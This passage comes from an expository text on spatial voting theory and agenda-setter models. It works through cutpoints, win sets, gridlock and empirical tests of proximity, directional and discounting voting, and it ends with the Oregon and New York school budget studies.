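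Let p be the proposal, q the status quo and x a voter's ideal point. The five voters again have ideal points of 10, 20, 30, 45 and 60 million. If they reject the proposal, last year's budget of 12 million carries over, so q is 12.

### The cutpoint

Voters with symmetric preferences choose whichever option is closer to their ideal point. They vote yes if

(x − p)² ≤ (x − q)².

Expanding both sides and cancelling x² gives p² − q² ≤ 2x(p − q). If the proposal is larger than the status quo, we can divide by 2(p − q), which leaves

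x ≥ (p + q)/2.

The cutpoint is the midpoint between the proposal p and the status quo q, (p + q)/2. If the proposal is larger than the status quo, voters with ideal points at or above the cutpoint vote yes, and the rest vote no. If the proposal is smaller, the yes votes come from voters at or below the cutpoint.

A proposal of 45 has a cutpoint of 28.5, so C, D and E vote for it and it passes. A proposal of 50 raises the cutpoint to 31, so C votes no and the proposal fails.

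| Proposal (millions) | 13 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutpoint | 12.5 | 16 | 21 | 28.5 | 31 | 56 |
| Yes votes out of five | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The number of yes votes is a poor guide to how much the voters like a proposal. Against the status quo of 12 million, a budget of 20 million gets four votes and a budget of 30 million gets only three, yet 30 million would beat 20 million in a direct vote. Even an increase to 13 million gets four votes, because four of the five voters want more than 12 million.

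### Acceptance sets and the win set

A voter with symmetric preferences would accept any proposal that is no further from his or her ideal point, x, than the status quo, q, is. The endpoints of this acceptance set are q and its mirror image on the other side of the ideal point, 2x − q.

| Voter | Ideal point | Acceptance set when q = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 to 12 |
| B | 20 | 12 to 28 |
| C | 30 | 12 to 48 |
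| D | 45 | 12 to 78 |
| E | 60 | 12 to 100 |

(For E the formula gives 108, but the axis stops at 100.)

As we saw earlier, the median voter is always in the majority when preferences are symmetric. Under simple majority rule, a proposal therefore passes exactly when C, the median voter, accepts it. The proposals that pass form the win set, which runs from 12 to 48, excluding 12 itself because it is the status quo. In general, if the median ideal point is m and the status quo is q, the win set runs from q to 2m − q, excluding q.

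The win set grows as the status quo moves away from the median. If rejecting the proposal would leave the group with no money, the win set runs from 0 to 60. If the status quo is 20, the win set shrinks to the budgets between 20 and 40, and if the status quo is at the median of 30, no other budget can pass. Voters will accept a wider range of budgets when the status quo is bad, which gives whoever controls the proposal more options.

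All this assumes that the same tax rule pays for the status quo and the proposal, which need not be true. Take the version of B described earlier, who pays half a percent of income in tax for each million spent. If the status quo is a budget of 5 million paid for by that tax, B accepts anything from 5 to about 48 million. If the state would pay for the 5 million instead, the status quo is more attractive, and B accepts only budgets between about 7 and 42 million. If the state would pay for 12 million, B prefers the status quo to any locally funded budget and votes against every proposal.

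### Voters with the same ideal points can vote differently

Suppose C dislikes overspending twice as much as underspending. The status quo is 18 million below C's ideal point, so C will accept a budget up to 9 million above that point. C's acceptance set now ends at 39 million instead of 48 million. If everyone's ideal point stays the same and the other voters still have symmetric preferences, a budget of 45 million loses by three votes to two. It would have won three to two if C's preferences were symmetric too.

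Any increase to 30 million or less passes whatever the shape of the voters' preferences, because C, D and E all prefer it to the status quo. But single-peakedness alone doesn't determine how a voter chooses when their ideal point lies strictly between the two options, as B's and C's do when the proposal is 45 million.

B's preferences can matter as much as C's. Suppose B minds overspending only a quarter as much as underspending. The status quo is 8 million too low for B, so B will accept up to 32 million too much, or a budget of 52 million. A proposal of 45 million now passes with the votes of B, D and E, while C votes against it. To find the largest budget that can pass, we rank the voters' upper limits instead of their ideal points. The limits here are 12, 52, 39, 78 and 100 million, so the largest budget that can pass is the third highest, 52 million.

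Voters still share a common cutpoint if their preferences are all lopsided in the same way. If all five voters dislike overspending twice as much as underspending, the cutpoint is two-thirds of the way from the status quo to the proposal. For a proposal of 45, the cutpoint is 34, so only D and E vote yes.

### Supermajorities and gridlock

If a change needs four votes out of five, no proposal can replace a budget between 20 and 45, because A and B block any increase and D and E block any cut.

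Political scientists call the range of policies that cannot be changed the gridlock interval. Its ends are the ideal points of B and D, the voters whose support a change needs. A status quo outside the interval can still be changed, but to fewer policies than under simple majority rule. With symmetric preferences and a status quo of 12, for example, the win set ends at 28 instead of 48 because B's acceptance set determines the result.

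The political scientist Keith Krehbiel used this idea in the 1990s to explain why US policy often stays the same even when a majority wants to change it. In his theory, known as pivotal politics, a minority in the legislature can block a bill by filibuster unless three-fifths of the members vote to end debate, and the president can block it by veto unless two-thirds of the members vote to override. Banks and Duggan (2003), in *A Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making*, combine these rules for a one-chamber legislature, where a bill needs the support of either two-thirds of the members, or three-fifths of them and the president.

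Suppose there are 100 members, with ideal points at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and the president's ideal point is 80. If the status quo is below 80, the president supports a small move to the right, so that move needs 60 votes. It gets them if the status quo is below 41, because members 41 to 100 then all want to move right. The president opposes a move to the left, which therefore needs 67 votes. It can get them only if the status quo is above 67, so nobody can change a policy between 41 and 67.

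If a new president has an ideal point of 20, the same reasoning gives a gridlock interval from 34 to 60. A policy at 65, which could not be changed under the old president, can now move left. A policy at 38, which could have moved right before, can no longer be changed. Under simple majority rule with no president, only policies between 50 and 51 would be gridlocked.

After a proposal fails, legislators can try another. In Banks and Duggan's model, a randomly chosen member makes a proposal in each round until one passes. On a single axis, a status quo inside the gridlock interval still survives forever, however much the legislators care about the future. If the status quo is just outside the interval, their proposals stay close to it.

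Gridlock sometimes breaks even though no member's ideal point has moved. In the mid-1990s, for example, the Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich and President Bill Clinton agreed on a major reform of the US welfare system. Hitt, Volden and Wiseman (2014), in *Spatial Models of Legislative Effectiveness*, attribute the agreement to the growing unpopularity of the existing system. They argue that policies differ in quality as well as position. Left and right may both support a well-designed programme and reject a failing one.

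In their model, a voter's loss is the squared distance between the policy and the ideal point, minus the policy's quality. If the proposal's quality exceeds the status quo's by g, the cutpoint for an increase moves from (p + q)/2 to

(p + q)/2 − g/(2(p − q)).

Suppose the five voters have a budget of 25 and need four votes to raise it to 35. The cutpoint is 30, so A and B vote no and the proposal fails. If the new budget comes with better management worth 200 units to everyone, the cutpoint falls to 20, B votes yes, and the proposal passes. The budget of 25 was inside the gridlock interval, but B will accept more spending than he or she wants in return for better management. Hitt and colleagues assume for simplicity that everyone values quality equally, but members of a polarised legislature might not agree on what counts as a well-run programme.

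### Do voters really choose the nearer option?

Most tests of the nearer-option rule, which researchers call proximity voting, come from elections. A voter choosing between two candidates faces much the same problem as one choosing between a proposal and the status quo, except that both options are promises. Two rival theories claim that voters use those promises differently than proximity voting assumes.

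Rabinowitz and Macdonald (1989), in *A Directional Theory of Issue Voting*, argue that most people have only a vague preference for moving policy in one direction, and that they differ in how strongly they feel about it. In their model, every issue has a neutral point n, and voters prefer candidates on their own side of it, especially those who take that side more intensely. A voter at x gives a candidate at c the score (x − n)(c − n).

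Suppose the neutral budget is 25 million. C, whose ideal budget is 30 million, slightly favours higher spending. A candidate who promises 30 million gets a score of 5 × 5 = 25, and one who promises 60 million gets 5 × 35 = 175. C votes for the second candidate, even though that candidate's promise is 30 million above C's ideal.

A directional voter above the neutral point votes for any proposed increase, and one below it votes against, regardless of the amount. So C, D and E would vote to raise the budget from 12 million to 100 million, and the proposal would pass.

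Rabinowitz and Macdonald avoid the most extreme predictions by assuming that voters penalise candidates outside a "region of acceptability". Merrill and Grofman (1998), in *Conceptualizing voter choice for directional and discounting models of two-candidate spatial competition*, object that nobody estimates the region's boundary from data, and that it seems odd for a candidate's appeal to drop suddenly there. They also point out that what counts as extreme depends on the voter, so a socialist and a right-wing voter won't place the boundary at the same point.

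The other rival model is discounting, which Grofman proposed in 1985. In this model, voters expect a candidate to move policy only part of the way from the status quo to what the candidate promised, and they choose the candidate whose expected result is closer to their ideal point.

Suppose C expects a candidate to deliver half of any promised change from the status quo of 12. A promise of 30 would then produce a budget of 21, and a promise of 60 would produce 36. The first result is 9 million from C's ideal point of 30 and the second is 6 million, so C votes for the candidate who promises 60. The best promise for C would be 48, because half of the promised increase of 36 would bring the budget to 30.

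Discounting also gives candidates a reason to promise different things. If C is the median voter and expects one candidate to deliver three-quarters of a promised change and the other to deliver half, Merrill and Grofman's formula implies that the first should promise 36 and the second 48. C then expects 30 from both.

The three rules often agree, as the following choices show. In each, the status quo is 12, the neutral point is 25, and discounters expect half of the promised change to happen.

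| Voter | Promises | Proximity | Directional | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (ideal point 45) | 20 or 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| C (ideal point 30) | 30 or 90 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| B (ideal point 20) | 10 or 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| C (ideal point 30) | 30 or 60 | 30 | 60 | 60 |

Only choices like the last three can tell us which rule a voter follows. D's vote for 45 fits all of them.

### Why surveys could not settle the question

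The first test, reported in *A Directional Theory of Issue Voting*, favoured the directional rule. It used data from the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters. Researchers then argued over the question for a decade, using data from half a dozen countries.

*No Evidence on Directional vs. Proximity Voting* (Lewis and King 1999) explains why researchers had made so little progress in deciding between the two theories. With the neutral point at zero, a proximity voter at x gives a candidate at c the score −(x − c)², which expands to −x² − c² + 2xc. A directional voter's score is xc. Both scores increase with xc, but only the proximity score has squared terms. The x² term is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the voter's choice. The theories therefore disagree about votes only in whether voters penalise candidates by c², that is, for being far from the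 neutral point.

Lewis and King estimated the weights on all three terms from a 1989 Norwegian survey in which people rated parties. The weight on x² was close to zero, as directional theory predicts. The weight on c² was mostly positive, as proximity theory predicts. Two other teams had used the same survey and found strong support for opposing theories. Lewis and King trace the disagreement to statistical assumptions that both teams left untested and that the data were too weak to test.

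One such assumption concerns where the parties stand. Surveys usually ask respondents to place the parties, and people may place a party they already like close to their own position, which would make proximity voting look more common than it is. Rabinowitz and Macdonald's side therefore used each party's average placement instead of each person's answer. But if parties present themselves differently to different voters, averaging introduces other errors. According to *The proximity and the directional theories of issue voting*, which uses American and German data, averaging tends to bias the results towards directional theory.

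Another problem is that the measures of proximity and direction are correlated. In *Representation in Congressional Campaigns*, Adams, Bishin and Dow (2004) found evidence for discounting or directional voting in US Senate elections, but couldn't tell which. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) reanalysed data from Adams and colleagues and found a high correlation between the parties' proximity advantage and directional advantage. The original approach had made proximity look like a significant disadvantage. Averaging over models that each used at most one of the two measures removed that implausible result and shrank the estimated effect of direction.

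Even perfect voting data cannot always distinguish voters who discount promises from voters who mix the proximity and directional rules. Merrill and Grofman prove that the two groups vote identically if the status quo is also the neutral point. Suppose the status quo and the neutral point are both 12, and the promises are 30 and 60. If voters expect half of each promised change, those with ideal points above 28.5 choose 60. Voters who give distance and direction equal weight in Merrill and Grofman's formula also switch at 28.5.

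### Tomz and Van Houweling's experiment

An experimenter can choose where the candidates stand, which avoids most of these problems. For *Candidate Positioning and Voter Choice* (2008), Tomz and Van Houweling surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults between December 2005 and June 2006. Respondents first placed themselves on a scale of federal health care policy from −5 to +5, with only the ends labelled. They then saw two candidates, A and B, on the same scale and chose between them on this issue alone. Finally, they said where they thought current government policy was. This question came last so that it would not prompt them to think about the status quo while choosing.

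The computer used each person's position to choose where to put the candidates. With purely random positions, only about 3% of the choices would have been informative. People at −5, 0 or +5 didn't continue, because their choices couldn't distinguish between the rules. Of the 1,564 people who finished, 1,045 made an informative choice.

These choices came in three kinds. In each, the proximity rule predicts that people will choose the first candidate, and the question is how many choose the second.

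| Rules that favour the second candidate | Respondents | Share choosing the second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 464 | 15.5% |
| Directional only | 261 | 25.7% |
| Directional and discounting | 320 | 44.7% |

If everyone follows one of the three rules, people choose the second candidate in the top row only by mistake. The error rate e is therefore 15.5%. In the middle row, the second candidate gets the votes of directional voters who don't make a mistake and of other voters who do. If the share of directional voters is s, the second candidate's vote is s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e, which equals e + s(1 − 2e). Solving for s gives

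s = (0.257 − 0.155)/(1 − 0.310) ≈ 14.7%.

Moving from the middle row to the bottom row adds only the discounters, whose share is 27.6% by the same calculation. The remaining 57.7% are proximity voters.

These shares depend on what we assume about voters' mistakes. If people are more likely to err when the choice is close, the share of directional voters falls to between 0.4% and 4.3%, and the share of proximity voters rises to between 63% and 71%. If instead some people choose at random and the rest never err, random choosers make up 31% of the sample and proximity voters only 40%. Proximity voting remains the most common rule under all these assumptions. The case for directional voting looks much weaker, because the share of directional voters is close to zero under some of them.

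Among political moderates, 38% discounted, compared with 19% of strong ideologues. About a quarter of strong partisans voted directionally, compared with only 3% of independents. People without a college degree were about twice as likely to vote directionally as people with one. These differences suggest that voters follow different rules, though the experiment couldn't rule out that many voters mix them.

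The design favours proximity voting. Respondents saw exact positions on a numbered line, which may have encouraged them to compare distances. They saw no party labels and considered only one issue, which allowed many intermediate positions. Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that directional voting may be more common on moral questions that people see as having two sides, and less common on budgets.

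### Later tests

In *Ideology and Evaluation in an Experimental Setting*, Claassen (2007) tested how people react to candidates when proximity and directional theory predict very different choices, and concluded that proximity matters and direction does not.

But in a survey experiment, Kropko and Banda (*Issue Scales, Information Cues, and the Proximity and Directional Models*) found that the way a researcher describes candidates' positions can push people towards either the proximity or the directional rule. Lewis and King had already raised the underlying problem, which is that a researcher can't tell whether a person who marks 4 on a scale means a moderate policy or a lukewarm commitment to one side. This objection has less force for budgets than for a scale from "liberal" to "conservative", because an amount of money is harder to read as a strength of feeling.

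Artiga González and Granic (2019), in *Spatial Voting Meets Spatial Policy Positions*, described candidates in words instead of placing them on a numbered line. Their 401 American participants read five statements from each of three candidates about the government's role in the economy. The left-wing candidate, for example, made three left-wing statements, one neutral one and one right-wing one. Each participant rated the candidates, and the experimenters then removed that participant's favourite from the race. Between 72% and 76% of participants voted for whichever of the other two was closer to their own position, depending on how the researchers converted the statements into positions.

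This shows that people can work out rough distances from ordinary political language, since participants on average placed the candidates close to the positions the researchers calculated by formula. It is weaker evidence about which rule they follow. Artiga González and Granic acknowledge that their design can't separate proximity voting from discounting. Many of the choices would also fit the directional rule. For example, a left-wing voter who has lost the left-wing candidate will choose the centrist over the right-winger under both the proximity and directional rules.

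Tiemann (2022), in *Conditions of proximity and directional voting*, used far more data than earlier researchers had, from surveys taken after parliamentary elections in more than 50 countries and territories. About a quarter of the voters had chosen a party that was neither closest to them nor their directional favourite. Of the rest, 43% had chosen a party that was both. Tiemann then narrowed the data to 49,009 voters in 108 elections for whom the two theories made different predictions. In this group, 63.1% had voted for the closest party and 36.9% for their directional favourite.

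Directional voters tended to have less education and political knowledge, and they more often supported opposition parties and parties with unclear positions. They were also more common in polarised party systems. Tiemann's surveys relied on voters' own placements of the parties, so voters may have placed the parties they favoured too close to themselves. The analysis also doesn't separate out discounters, who choose a more extreme party because they expect it to deliver only part of its programme. Some of the 36.9% may be discounters, which could explain why the figure is so much higher than the 14.7% in Tomz and Van Houweling's experiment.

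In real elections, other things matter besides distance. Simas (2013), in *Proximity voting in the 2010 U.S. House elections*, placed voters and both candidates on the same ideological scale. Voters' relative distance to the candidates significantly affected their votes, even alongside party loyalty and incumbency, but the size of the effect depended on the type of candidate and the voter's attachment to a party.

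Few of these studies look at votes on proposals. Merrill and Grofman cite an exception, a 1992 study by Glenn Platt, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, which found that the proximity rule explained votes in the US Congress better than the directional rule. Voters also have less reason to discount a proposal than a campaign promise. If a referendum sets next year's budget at 45 million, the budget will normally be 45 million. If voters expected the authorities to carry out only half of the change, C would accept a proposal of up to 84 instead of 48.

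### Uncertainty, status quo bias and abstention

Voters usually know the status quo better than the proposal. A library planned at 45 million might actually cost 40 or 50. Suppose all three costs are equally likely. If C's losses rise in proportion to distance, C's expected loss is 15, the same as if the cost were guaranteed to be 45. If C's losses rise with the square of the distance, the expected loss is about 242, compared with 225 for the guaranteed cost, so C prefers the guarantee.

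Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, tested how voters react to unclear party positions. When participants saw a party's position as a range of three neighbouring points, with known odds, they liked the party no less than one with an exact position. Tomz and Van Houweling had found much the same in 2009. But when a written description left participants unsure where the party stood, its support fell, and this may be partly because they thought less of a party that seemed confused. If people react to proposals in the same way, a budget with a published range of costs should do about as well as one with an exact cost, and a plan nobody can explain should do worse.

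People may also favour the status quo simply because it is the status quo, or because they feel the losses from a change more keenly than the gains. Suppose voters say yes only if the proposal is at least 6 million closer to their ideal point than the status quo is. For a proposal of 45, this status quo bias raises the cutpoint from 28.5 to 31.5, and C votes no. C's acceptance set shrinks to the budgets from 18 to 42, losing the smallest increases as well as the largest. For example, C now rejects a rise from 12 to 15 million because it brings the budget only 3 million closer to C's ideal point.

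This makes a no vote hard to interpret. C might reject 45 million because C strongly dislikes overspending, is attached to the current budget, has an ideal point below 28.5, or made a mistake.

Some people won't vote. If losses are proportional to distance, the outcome matters least to those near the cutpoint. When the proposal is 45, C is only 3 million closer to it than to the status quo, while the difference is 17 million for B and 33 million for each of the others. If people vote only when the difference is at least 5 million, C abstains and the vote is tied 2–2. Whether the proposal then passes depends on how the rules treat ties. If they require yes votes from a majority of all five members, C's abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

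## What can someone who controls the proposal obtain?

Against a status quo of 12 million, the five voters would pass any budget up to 48 million. The budget they get depends on who writes the proposal. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, only one person or body, the agenda setter, can write it. The setter knows every voter's preferences, wants the largest possible budget and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

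Romer and Rosenthal had in mind officials such as school superintendents. The model works the same way whether a superintendent believes that the community needs better schools or just enjoys running a large organisation.

### The setter's best proposal

With symmetric preferences, the setter proposes the largest budget that C, the median voter, will accept. That budget is 60 million if the status quo is 0, 48 million if it is 12 million, and 40 million if it is 20 million. If the status quo is 30 million, the budget stays there.

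Every million cut from the status quo therefore adds a million to the final budget. C votes for the proposal each time but is no better off than if it had failed. Two candidates competing for these votes would both promise 30, but the setter has no competitor, so C can't get a better offer by rejecting this one.

Oddly, most voters can gain when the setter is allowed to spend some money without their approval. Suppose all spending used to require a vote, but a new law lets the setter spend 20 million without one. The status quo rises from 0 to 20, and the final budget falls from 60 to 40. A, B, C and D all prefer 40 to 60, so four of the five voters are better off.

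Romer and Rosenthal applied this to a bill before the US Congress in 1976, which would have made federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. The bill's supporters wanted to cut waste, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that it could increase waste in programmes that most legislators wanted to keep, because an agency could then make Congress choose between its proposal and no programme at all. This would be most likely if committees were too busy to examine the agency's proposals properly.

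### Why a worse status quo leads to a higher budget

The exact figures above depend on symmetric preferences, but the direction of the effect requires only that preferences be single-peaked. Suppose two possible status quos, q₁ < q₀, both lie below the median voter's ideal point, and a proposal p is larger than both.

1. Suppose a voter votes for p when the status quo is q₀. This voter likes p at least as much as q₀.
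2. On the axis, q₀ lies between q₁ and p. Single-peaked preferences have no valleys, so the voter must prefer q₀ to at least one of the other two.
3. The voter doesn't prefer q₀ to p, so he or she must prefer q₀ to q₁.
4. The voter therefore also prefers p to q₁, and votes for p when the status quo is q₁.

So p gets at least as many votes against the lower status quo, q₁, as against the higher one, q₀. Any proposal that passes against q₀ also passes against q₁, and the largest budget the setter can get is at least as high under q₁ as under q₀.

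This applies only when the status quo is below the median. If the status quo is 45, A, B, C and D all vote against any increase, so the setter keeps the status quo. The proof also assumes that taxes raised under the same rule pay for both the status quo and the proposal.

### A setter who does not want the largest budget

Suppose D is the setter and wants a budget of 45 million, not the largest one possible.

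| Status quo | 0 | 12 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final budget if the setter wants the most | 60 | 48 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Final budget if the setter's ideal point is 45 | 45 | 45 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 45 |

D could pass 60 against a status quo of 0, but prefers 45, which also passes. D gets 45 from any other status quo below 15 too. If the status quo is between 15 and 45, D does what the budget-maximiser would do. If it is above 45, D proposes a cut, which the budget-maximiser never would.

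The setter can also choose not to make a proposal. If A is the setter and the status quo is 12, a majority would like more spending, but A wants only 10 and so proposes nothing. If the status quo is 45, A proposes 15, the smallest budget that C will accept. A setter can therefore keep spending below the median as well as above it.

### The bridge

So far, the status quo has been a point on the same axis as the proposals, but in Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example it is not. A highway department wants to replace an old bridge, which it must demolish to build the new one. The proposals are budgets for the new bridge, and the status quo is the old bridge, which doesn't correspond to any of those budgets.

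Take only B, C and D, whose ideal budgets for a new bridge are 20, 30 and 45 million. Suppose each of them likes the old bridge as much as a new one whose budget differs from their ideal by a certain amount, which is the same for all three. The better the old bridge, the smaller that amount, and the narrower the range of budgets each will accept.

| Distance | B accepts | C accepts | D accepts | Largest budget that passes |
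|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0–40 | 10–50 | 25–65 | 50 |
| 8 | 12–28 | 22–38 | 37–53 | 38 |
| 6 | 14–26 | 24–36 | 39–51 | 26 |
| 4 | 16–24 | 26–34 | 41–49 | none |

As before, the setter gets less when the status quo is better, but the voter who limits the setter is no longer always the median voter. In the first two rows, C limits the setter, with an upper limit of 50 and then 38. In the third row, no budget is acceptable to both C and D any longer, so the setter has to win over B instead, and the budget drops to 26. In Romer and Rosenthal's version, with differently shaped preferences, the decisive voter changes four times as the old bridge improves.

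Majority preferences can also cycle, even though everyone's preferences over new budgets are single-peaked. When the distance is 6, B and D would rather keep the old bridge than spend 30 million on a new one. B and C would rather spend 25 million than keep the old bridge, and C and D prefer 30 million to 25 million. The setter's single proposal of 26 million produces a decision despite the cycle, and Romer and Rosenthal count this as an advantage of agenda control.

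But if the old bridge is very bad, the setter can pass a budget that every voter thinks is too high. At a distance of 40, C and D accept 70 million, although all three voters would prefer 45 million.

### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon's school districts offered a good test because their status quos differed widely, for reasons that had little to do with current officials. School boards needed voters' approval to spend more than an amount called the reversion. Romer and Rosenthal explain that the state constitution tied this amount to what the district had spent in 1916, plus 6% a year. Some districts could run their schools on the reversion, while others had a reversion close to zero. In the districts with the lowest reversions, schools sometimes closed for months when voters kept rejecting the proposed budgets.

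If officials give the median voter the budget he or she wants, the reversion shouldn't affect spending, but if they want the largest budget, a low reversion should raise spending.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon districts that voted on their budgets in 1971. If voters rejected a budget, the district could hold another vote. Sixty-nine districts passed a budget on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and four on the fourth.

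Ladha and colleagues estimated what each district would spend given its residents' incomes, the tax cost of an extra dollar per student and the number of students per family. They then looked for an additional effect of the reversion, allowing for a threshold below which schools couldn't open. They estimated this threshold at $211 per student. Districts with reversions just below it proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts with reversions just above it. The average proposal was $957 per student, so the effect was well over $100 per student.

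Oregon districts that held no vote provide similar evidence. The model predicts that their boards will spend everything the law allows without a vote (the reversion), because they want to spend more but expect voters to refuse. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987) report in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* that these districts together spent over 99% of their reversions.

### Turnout, learning and ignorance

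A setter who knew exactly how everyone would vote would never lose, yet voters in 42 of the 111 districts rejected the first proposal. One explanation is that setters can't predict who will turn out.

Suppose the status quo is 12 and, depending on turnout, the largest budget that can pass is either 40 or 60, with equal chances at every vote. With only one vote, the setter should propose 40, which is certain to pass, because proposing 60 gives an average of 36. With two votes, the setter should propose 60 first and then 40 if it fails, for an average of 50. A setter with several chances may therefore lose the first vote after taking a sensible gamble, and should make each new proposal smaller than the last.

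The Oregon setters didn't follow this pattern. Of the 42 districts that voted a second time, 16 voted on the same budget again and three on a slightly higher one. The other 23 cut their proposals, but only ten by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues also found no clear sign that setters learned from the size of a defeat. They estimated that setters corrected their errors by 22%, with a standard error just as large. With so few repeat votes, they could easily have missed modest learning.

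Resubmitting a budget without reducing it may still have been reasonable. Ladha and colleagues describe a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then passed the same one at a second vote because more women with school-age children turned out. In some Oregon districts, the number of no votes fell even as turnout rose substantially, so some people may have changed their minds as closure approached. The basic model leaves out both reactions because it assumes that everyone votes and preferences stay fixed.

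A more awkward finding is that voters behaved almost exactly as if state aid didn't exist. Oregon gave its school districts an average of $229 per student whether or not the local budget passed. A dollar of this aid led to about a dollar of extra spending, with no cut in local taxes.

The aid was also part of the reversion, and on average it was larger than the $211 that Ladha and colleagues estimated a district needed to open its schools. If voters had taken the aid fully into account, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. Much of the setters' power in Oregon may therefore have come from voters who believed the status quo was worse than it was. But Ladha and colleagues inferred this ignorance from spending and votes, not from asking voters what they knew.

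### New York's school budgets

In New York, a district whose voters rejected the budget could adopt a "contingency" budget. This kept the schools open but might cut extras such as sports between schools, so setters there had a much weaker threat. Romer and colleagues studied 544 districts outside the cities in the 1975–76 school year. Voters in 142 of them rejected the first proposal. Of the 120 districts that tried again, 65 succeeded, and 60 districts eventually adopted contingency budgets.

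Romer and colleagues couldn't measure the reversion in districts that passed a budget, so they looked at the size of the majorities instead. A setter who asks for as much as possible should win narrowly, and usually by less than one who proposes the median voter's ideal budget. Suppose ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 60 million and the status quo is 12 million. A proposal of 48 million gets 50% of the vote, while a proposal of 30 million gets 65%.

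| Students in the district | Districts | Average yes vote, first proposal | Share rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3,000 | 362 | 63.9% | 21% |
| 3,000 to 6,000 | 111 | 55.0% | 31% |
| Over 6,000 | 71 | 49.9% | 46% |

Large districts look like the setter model and small ones look more like the median voter model. Perhaps officials in large districts are more ambitious, or voters there find it harder to monitor them.

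But voters in large districts may disagree more about spending. If the ideal points in the example ran only from 20 to 40, a proposal of 30 would get 95% of the vote instead of 65%, with the same median and status quo. Romer and colleagues concluded that greater disagreement was the main reason for the link between district size and votes. They still estimated that a district with 10,000 students would spend 9.6% more per student than a similar one with 1,000. That difference could come from ambitious officials or from differences in what large districts need or want.

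The second votes are harder to explain without the setter model. Second proposals got about half the vote on average in districts of every size. If officials had aimed for the median and misjudged it the first time, their next proposal should have been popular.

Romer and colleagues also found that proposals got fewer votes when they were high relative to a district's income and tax costs. A budget 11% above the usual level would turn an expected win with 53.4% of the vote into a narrow defeat. This suggests that voters limit spending, but it doesn't show how close to the limit officials try to get.

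### Oregon changes the status quo

Comparing districts cannot rule out that those with low reversions differ in some other way. In 1987, Oregon introduced a "safety net", which lasted until 1990 and let districts spend at least as much as the year before, in cash terms, if voters rejected a budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that the safety net sharply limited setters' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion.

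The model predicts this, and the evidence is stronger than a comparison of districts alone because the law changed the threat. The model also implies that a safety net won't undo past increases. If the five voters passed 48 million last year because the status quo was 12, their new status quo is 48. The setter can't get more and won't propose less. Only inflation reduces the budget's real value, until it falls below the median voter's ideal point and an increase can pass again.

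### A second proposal

Rosenthal (1990) acknowledges in *The Setter Model* that the model places "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". One restriction is that voters choose between the proposal and the status quo without considering what the setter might propose next.

If the setter knows the voters' preferences and the only issue is the size of one budget, the restriction to a single proposal makes no difference. If the setter proposes 48 and it fails, the setter can propose 48 again, so C has no reason to hold out for less. *Extreme Agenda Setting Power in Dynamic Bargaining Games* (Duggan and Ma, 2017) cites two earlier models in which the setter can keep proposing until something passes. In both, the setter obtains the same result as with a single proposal.

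Uncertainty about voters' preferences changes what the setter can obtain. A setter who follows a rejected budget with a smaller one seems to be in the same position as a seller who may cut the price later. Keen customers wait for the lower price, and in the extreme case the seller loses all power to charge more than cost. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase.

*The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2022) shows why single-peaked preferences can preserve the setter's bargaining power. Unlike a customer, who always wants a lower price, a voter doesn't always want a smaller budget. Suppose the status quo is 0 and the decisive voter's ideal point, which only the voter knows, is 15 with probability three-quarters and 50 with probability one-quarter.

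If the setter can make only one proposal, the best choice is 30, which passes in both cases. A proposal of 100 would pass only a quarter of the time.

If the setter can make two proposals, the first can be 70 million. A voter whose ideal point is 15 million rejects this, and the setter then proposes 30 million, which passes. A voter whose ideal point is 50 million can foresee the offer of 30 million and likes it no better than 70 million, since both are 20 million from that ideal point. If this voter accepts 70 million, the average budget is 40 million instead of 30 million. This assumes that neither side minds a short delay.

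The voter accepts 70 for fear of getting too little later. A large enough second proposal would remove that fear. If the lower of the two possible ideal points were 30, the second proposal would be 60, and a voter who wanted 50 would reject any first proposal above 60. The setter would then get 60 whichever ideal point the voter had, the same as with one proposal.

In Rosenthal and Zame's model (*Sequential referenda with sophisticated voters*, 2022), the setter never does worse with two chances to make a proposal than with one. Voters' foresight can help or hurt the setter, depending on how their preferences are distributed, and for some distributions it removes the benefit of the second chance entirely. Voters can also gain from a second proposal, because they and the setter both want to avoid a very bad status quo.

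The setter may do better by starting low, a strategy that *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) calls "leapfrogging". The setter first makes a modest proposal that appeals only to a voter who wants a small change. If the voter rejects it, the setter learns that the voter wants more and can credibly propose a larger change. This works only because a voter with a high ideal point may turn down a modest proposal as too small.

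Evdokimov also shows that a stricter voting rule can raise budgets under some conditions, contrary to the common view. Romer and colleagues estimated that raising the required vote share from 50% to 60% would cut school spending in New York by about 5%, and raising it to two-thirds would cut it by about 9%. They assumed that officials would respond only by aiming for larger majorities. But a stricter rule also forces the setter to make a smaller second proposal, which makes rejecting the first one riskier. In the example above, if the second proposal fell from 30 to 20, a voter who wanted 50 would accept up to 80 the first time instead of 70. This effect can outweigh the need for a larger majority, but Evdokimov doesn't test it on actual budgets.

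New York voters reject proposals much less often than they did in the 1970s. Evdokimov reports that they turned down between 0.7% and 2.4% of first proposals each year from 2015 to 2019, compared with 26% in the sample of Romer and colleagues. Setters may have become better at judging how much voters will accept, or they may have stopped proposing amounts so close to that limit.

### Changing a budget that has already passed

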